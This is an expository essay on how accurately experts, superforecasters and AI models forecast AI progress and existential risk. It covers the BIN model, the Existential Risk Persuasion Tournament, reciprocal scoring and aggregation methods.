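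The Millennium Prize forecast is weaker evidence than it looks for a similar reason. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. If the crowd's reading was 0.5 too low, as in the earlier example, the real chance was about 13%. A solution was therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the crowd had that bias than if its forecast was sound, and that ratio should change our opinion only modestly.

Todd's account of why his forecasts were too low includes both explanations. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would keep to the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts were too low. He also says he didn't fully appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If many forecasters make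 this mistake, averaging their forecasts won't correct it.

The FrontierMath forecasts are also evidence that bad luck doesn't fully explain the errors. The AI Digest respondents forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Months later, most LEAP forecasters expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. Fast progress was therefore foreseeable, at least to the AI Digest respondents, who may have been right partly because they expected fast progress on everything.

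Scoring questions early makes the record look worse than it is. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until 2030. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that even a perfect forecaster's probabilities look too low if we include resolved questions whose deadlines are still in the future. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions had such deadlines, yet including them raised the frequency of yes, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points. Several of the LEAP results have this problem. AI has already passed the forecasts for FrontierMath and revenue, so those misses are real, but we may not learn which forecasts for the end of 2026 were too high until the year is over.

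To tell a lasting bias from one period of fast progress, we would need a set of questions chosen in advance and scored only after every deadline had passed, with new forecasts each year. A fast year can surprise sound forecasters, but they adjust their next forecasts, so the outcome should be above their median only about half the time. The chance of it being above their median five years in a row would be about one in 32.

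Asking about the milestones jointly would also help. The forecasters in the example above would give a 20% chance that all ten milestones arrive together. If real forecasters gave that outcome almost no chance, they couldn't later say they had allowed for a fast year. Lehmann recommends asking how likely an event is at each point in time, which lets researchers score the forecasts at any date without favoring early arrivals.

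### What the question asks

Surveys can reveal a shared error before the outcome is known. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts that Katja Grace of AI Impacts began surveying AI researchers in 2016, when 352 replied. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked about full automation in two ways. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't give an even chance for every *occupation* until 2116.

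Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, let alone 69 years later. Surveying another thousand researchers would make both dates more precise but wouldn't close the gap. At least one of the wordings must produce a shared error, though we can't tell which from the gap alone. Quoting only one date can make experts sound bold or cautious. For example, a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites 2116, without the earlier date, to argue that experts are far more conservative than AI companies.

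Smaller differences in wording matter too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This is hard to compare with AI Impacts' forecast of 2054, which seems much less optimistic, because counting help makes the standard easier to meet and the two surveys asked different people.

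LEAP also had to correct a report because of how it had framed a question. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the question asked forecasters to predict other people's later judgments, which isn't the same as giving the probability of an event. For example, a forecaster who thinks a scenario is 60% likely might predict that 90% of a panel will eventually say it came true, because by then the panel will know.

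### AI systems as forecasters of AI

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, as *The Copier Line* recounts. In a more direct comparison, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

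This success doesn't seem to carry over to AI progress. Alexander says the top AI forecasters have underestimated it along with the top humans, and both gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem. We might expect this if AI forecasters learn from human writing and rely on the same history.

Some evidence suggests that AI models make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging the three models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. The human forecasters' bias across five subject areas already resembled the models' bias before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that the models picked it up from people, although five areas is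 a very small sample.

The correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how much bias the models share. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because they miss every outcome by the same amount. Some of the correlation must come from outcomes that none of the models could have known. The models are also several generations old, and they gave "yes" too high a probability on average, whereas forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. The study gives a reason to expect shared errors among AI forecasters, but it doesn't show that they share a tendency to underestimate AI progress.

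Adding more AI forecasters is unlikely to solve the problem. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots scored almost as well as the professionals. But selecting the best forecasters for AI questions requires track records on AI questions, and most of those are still short.

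## Forecasts that resolve decades from now or never

People who forecast AI benchmarks and revenue are building track records, but nobody has one on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Without outcomes, we can't estimate the BIN model, so we can't say how much of the disagreement about AI risk reflects knowledge.

### Why the spread of forecasts is not enough

In the BIN model, information is the part of a forecaster's impression that is correlated with the outcome, and noise is the part that isn't. Without an outcome, researchers can't tell from the forecasts alone how much is information and how much is noise.

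Suppose a group has no bias and has forecast hundreds of unresolved questions, each with a base rate of 50%. We convert the forecasts to the probit scale, on which 50% is 0 and 84% is 1, and find that their variance is 1. In the model, that variance equals (information + noise) / (1 − information), so many combinations of information and noise give 1. We calculated the Brier scores below from the model's definitions.

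| Information | Noise | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so forecasters like those in the first row are worth listening to, and the others do worse than someone who always says 50%. Yet all three kinds give the same range of forecasts in the same proportions, so asking them more questions wouldn't tell them apart. Bias is hard to detect for the same reason. A low average forecast could come from an unbiased group forecasting a rare event, or from a group whose forecasts are too low for a more common one.

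Satopää and colleagues avoided this problem by using only resolved questions, none of which was open for more than 180 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period about 160 times as long as that limit.

Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. A forecast of zero therefore gets the best score whenever the question is scored, whatever the risk was. Survival would also be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person gives extinction a 20% chance and another gives it 0.1%, survival is only about 1.25 times as likely on the second view as on the first.

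### A study that waited 25 years

Old forecasts could help, but few are usable. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to judge and few included probabilities. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without defining the term.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which Satopää co-wrote, avoids these problems. It scores forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Four of the 1988 group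 and 11 of the 1997 group counted as proliferation specialists, and nine of the 1997 group counted as border specialists. The rest were highly educated generalists.

| Subject and horizon | How often change happened | Brier score of always forecasting that frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
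| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nobody could have known the frequencies in advance, so beating them was an achievement. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation. They gave countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from generalists, and they gave lower probabilities than generalists did to countries that stayed non-nuclear. Specialists had no advantage on border changes. Errors grew with time on both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may arise because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while border changes depend on less developed political science.

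The proliferation result comes from very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan accounts for half of the "yes" outcomes, because it counts separately for each survey and time horizon.

The researchers list other weaknesses. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose slow-moving subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Human extinction would fail this selection rule because its base rate is zero. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and they could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round a 3% risk down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of their answers.

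Their questions about nuclear war are closer to questions about AI. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for cataclysms because it penalizes forecasters much more severely than Brier scoring does for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

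### How risk adds up

Forecasts for different horizons should also fit together. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

because (1 − f)^T is the chance of escaping every time. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63.4%. One common mistake is to add up the years and get 100%. Another is to stay close to the first number, as if the risk for the century were also about 1%.

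Tetlock and colleagues tested how well the rule, applied to each person's 5-year forecast, predicted that person's later forecasts. Its predictions were off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for simple addition. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years then raised their forecasts too little. Proliferation specialists came closest to the rule.

The rule assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant, and for AI it is neither. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the risk is 2% a year and a 50% chance that it is zero. Our risk for next year is 1%, but our risk for the century is 43%, not the 63% that a known 1% risk every year would give, because each safe year is evidence that the risk is zero.

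AI risk may also rise steeply. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.0001% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 and a 0.38% chance by 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, the 2030 figure would imply only about 0.001% by 2100. These forecasters evidently expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030, so if AI has not caused extinction by then, we will have learned almost nothing about whether they were right.

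### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams and the institute report that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, with horizons from two years to the end of the century. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organizers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

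According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. (The question also counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.)

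Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of argument. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where a result was unlikely to embarrass them soon. The format may also have contributed. Participants commenting on the announcement described hastily written notes, slow replies and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

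Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. In the survey, superforecasters put human extinction by 2100 at 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070, while experts put it at 6%, which is still six times as high.

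By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
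| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical individual in either group did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

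The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions on mixed subjects are a poor measure of anyone's skill at forecasting AI. But neither side can cite the results to support its view of extinction risk.

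### What the disagreement could be

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The gap between these forecasts is roughly 2 on the probit scale, compared with a bias of 0.46 for untrained individuals in the geopolitical tournaments.

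Noise that differs from person to person is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because it mostly cancels out within each group. Some of the gap exists because the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed. But the gap was also large in the original tournament, where participants weren't chosen for disagreement.

The gap between the groups barely shrank when they explained themselves to each other in the tournament, which is some evidence against one group having more information. It doesn't rule it out, because in Satopää's sense a person has to *use* evidence as well as have it. A superforecaster can read an argument that advanced AI will seek power and give it no weight. Doing so loses information if the argument is good and avoids noise if it is bad.

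Bias in at least one group seems more likely. In the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear war. A general tendency to see more or less danger could explain this pattern more easily than special knowledge of AI could. About 42% of experts had also attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. But people may join the movement because they already find the arguments about AI risk convincing, and those arguments may be right.

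The groups may also have started from different base rates. The BIN model has no term for this, because it assumes each set of questions has a single base rate.

The way a question is asked can also shift everyone's answer. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds and different examples. Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but nobody seems to have tested how much less.

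### Substitutes for a score

**Satopää's Regularized Bayesian Aggregator** is meant for one-off events, so it needs no track record. It assumes the forecasters all start from the base rate and uses how far each has moved from it to estimate how their information is dispersed. Tetlock and colleagues tested it on the forecasts from 1988 and 1997 by drawing 500 random crowds of each size. With enough forecasters, it beat the simple average at 5 and 10 years, while the simple average was slightly better at 25. They suggest that specialized knowledge still matters for forecasts ten years ahead, but that disagreement between forecasts 25 years ahead is mostly noise.

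If that is right, a plain average is a sensible choice for long-range AI forecasts. But the difference at 25 years was small, and the aggregator had the advantage of base rates that researchers measured afterwards. AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate, which is also an obstacle to extremizing. Anyone using the aggregator also has to assume how much of the spread in forecasts is noise, because there are no outcomes from which to estimate this.

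**Predictions of other people's answers** are another source of evidence. In *Boosting the wisdom of crowds within a single judgment problem* (2023), Asa Palley and Satopää ask each person for an estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. A simple average gives too much weight to evidence that everyone shares and too little to what only some people know. The guesses give some indication of which evidence is shared, and the method uses them to weight each person's estimate.

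This works only if people reason sensibly about what others know. Like any weighted average, it also can't remove an error that everyone shares.

**Reciprocal scoring** rewards forecasters for accurately predicting each other's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly assigning top forecasters to separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams get feedback within days, even on a question about 2100. If each team expects the other to think hard and report its best guess, its best strategy is to do the same. The rules have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing, which could also earn good scores if everyone did them.

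But the best strategy is still to predict the other team's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk, but both teams' estimates are 0.5 too low on the probit scale, so both answer 4%. Each team has predicted the other's answer exactly and gets full marks. A forecaster who notices the mistake loses points by answering 10% and gets full marks only by answering 4%.

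In the tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030, people who predicted others well gave lower risks of extinction. This may not mean that the lower figures are more accurate, because people often assume that others think as they do, and someone who does this will predict the median well just by being close to it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which we'd expect if they made this assumption, whether or not they are right about AI. Superforecasters also owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may know each other's views, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts.

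The newsletter Predictions argues that long-range forecasts like these are closer to opinion polls. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves call such scores imperfect proxies that should be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias or help predict real outcomes. They prefer the BIN model for separating these effects, but it can do so only on questions that resolve.

**Short-run indicators** do resolve, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend clusters of early-warning questions, each strongly correlated with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the others. How strongly a question correlates with the long-run outcome is a matter of judgment, since nobody can measure a correlation with an outcome that has never occurred. Weak correlation between the questions is hard to achieve for AI because one better model can move many indicators at once.

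The participants in the AI-risk collaboration looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Probability theory limits how far an answer can move a skeptic, because someone's current forecast must equal the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A skeptic at 0.12% can therefore expect to rise to 20% only after an event they now consider at most 0.6% likely. An event they consider 10% likely could raise them to 1.2% at most.

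One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, that would count heavily in the experts' favor on the pace of AI, but it would not show whether such an AI is likely to kill everyone.
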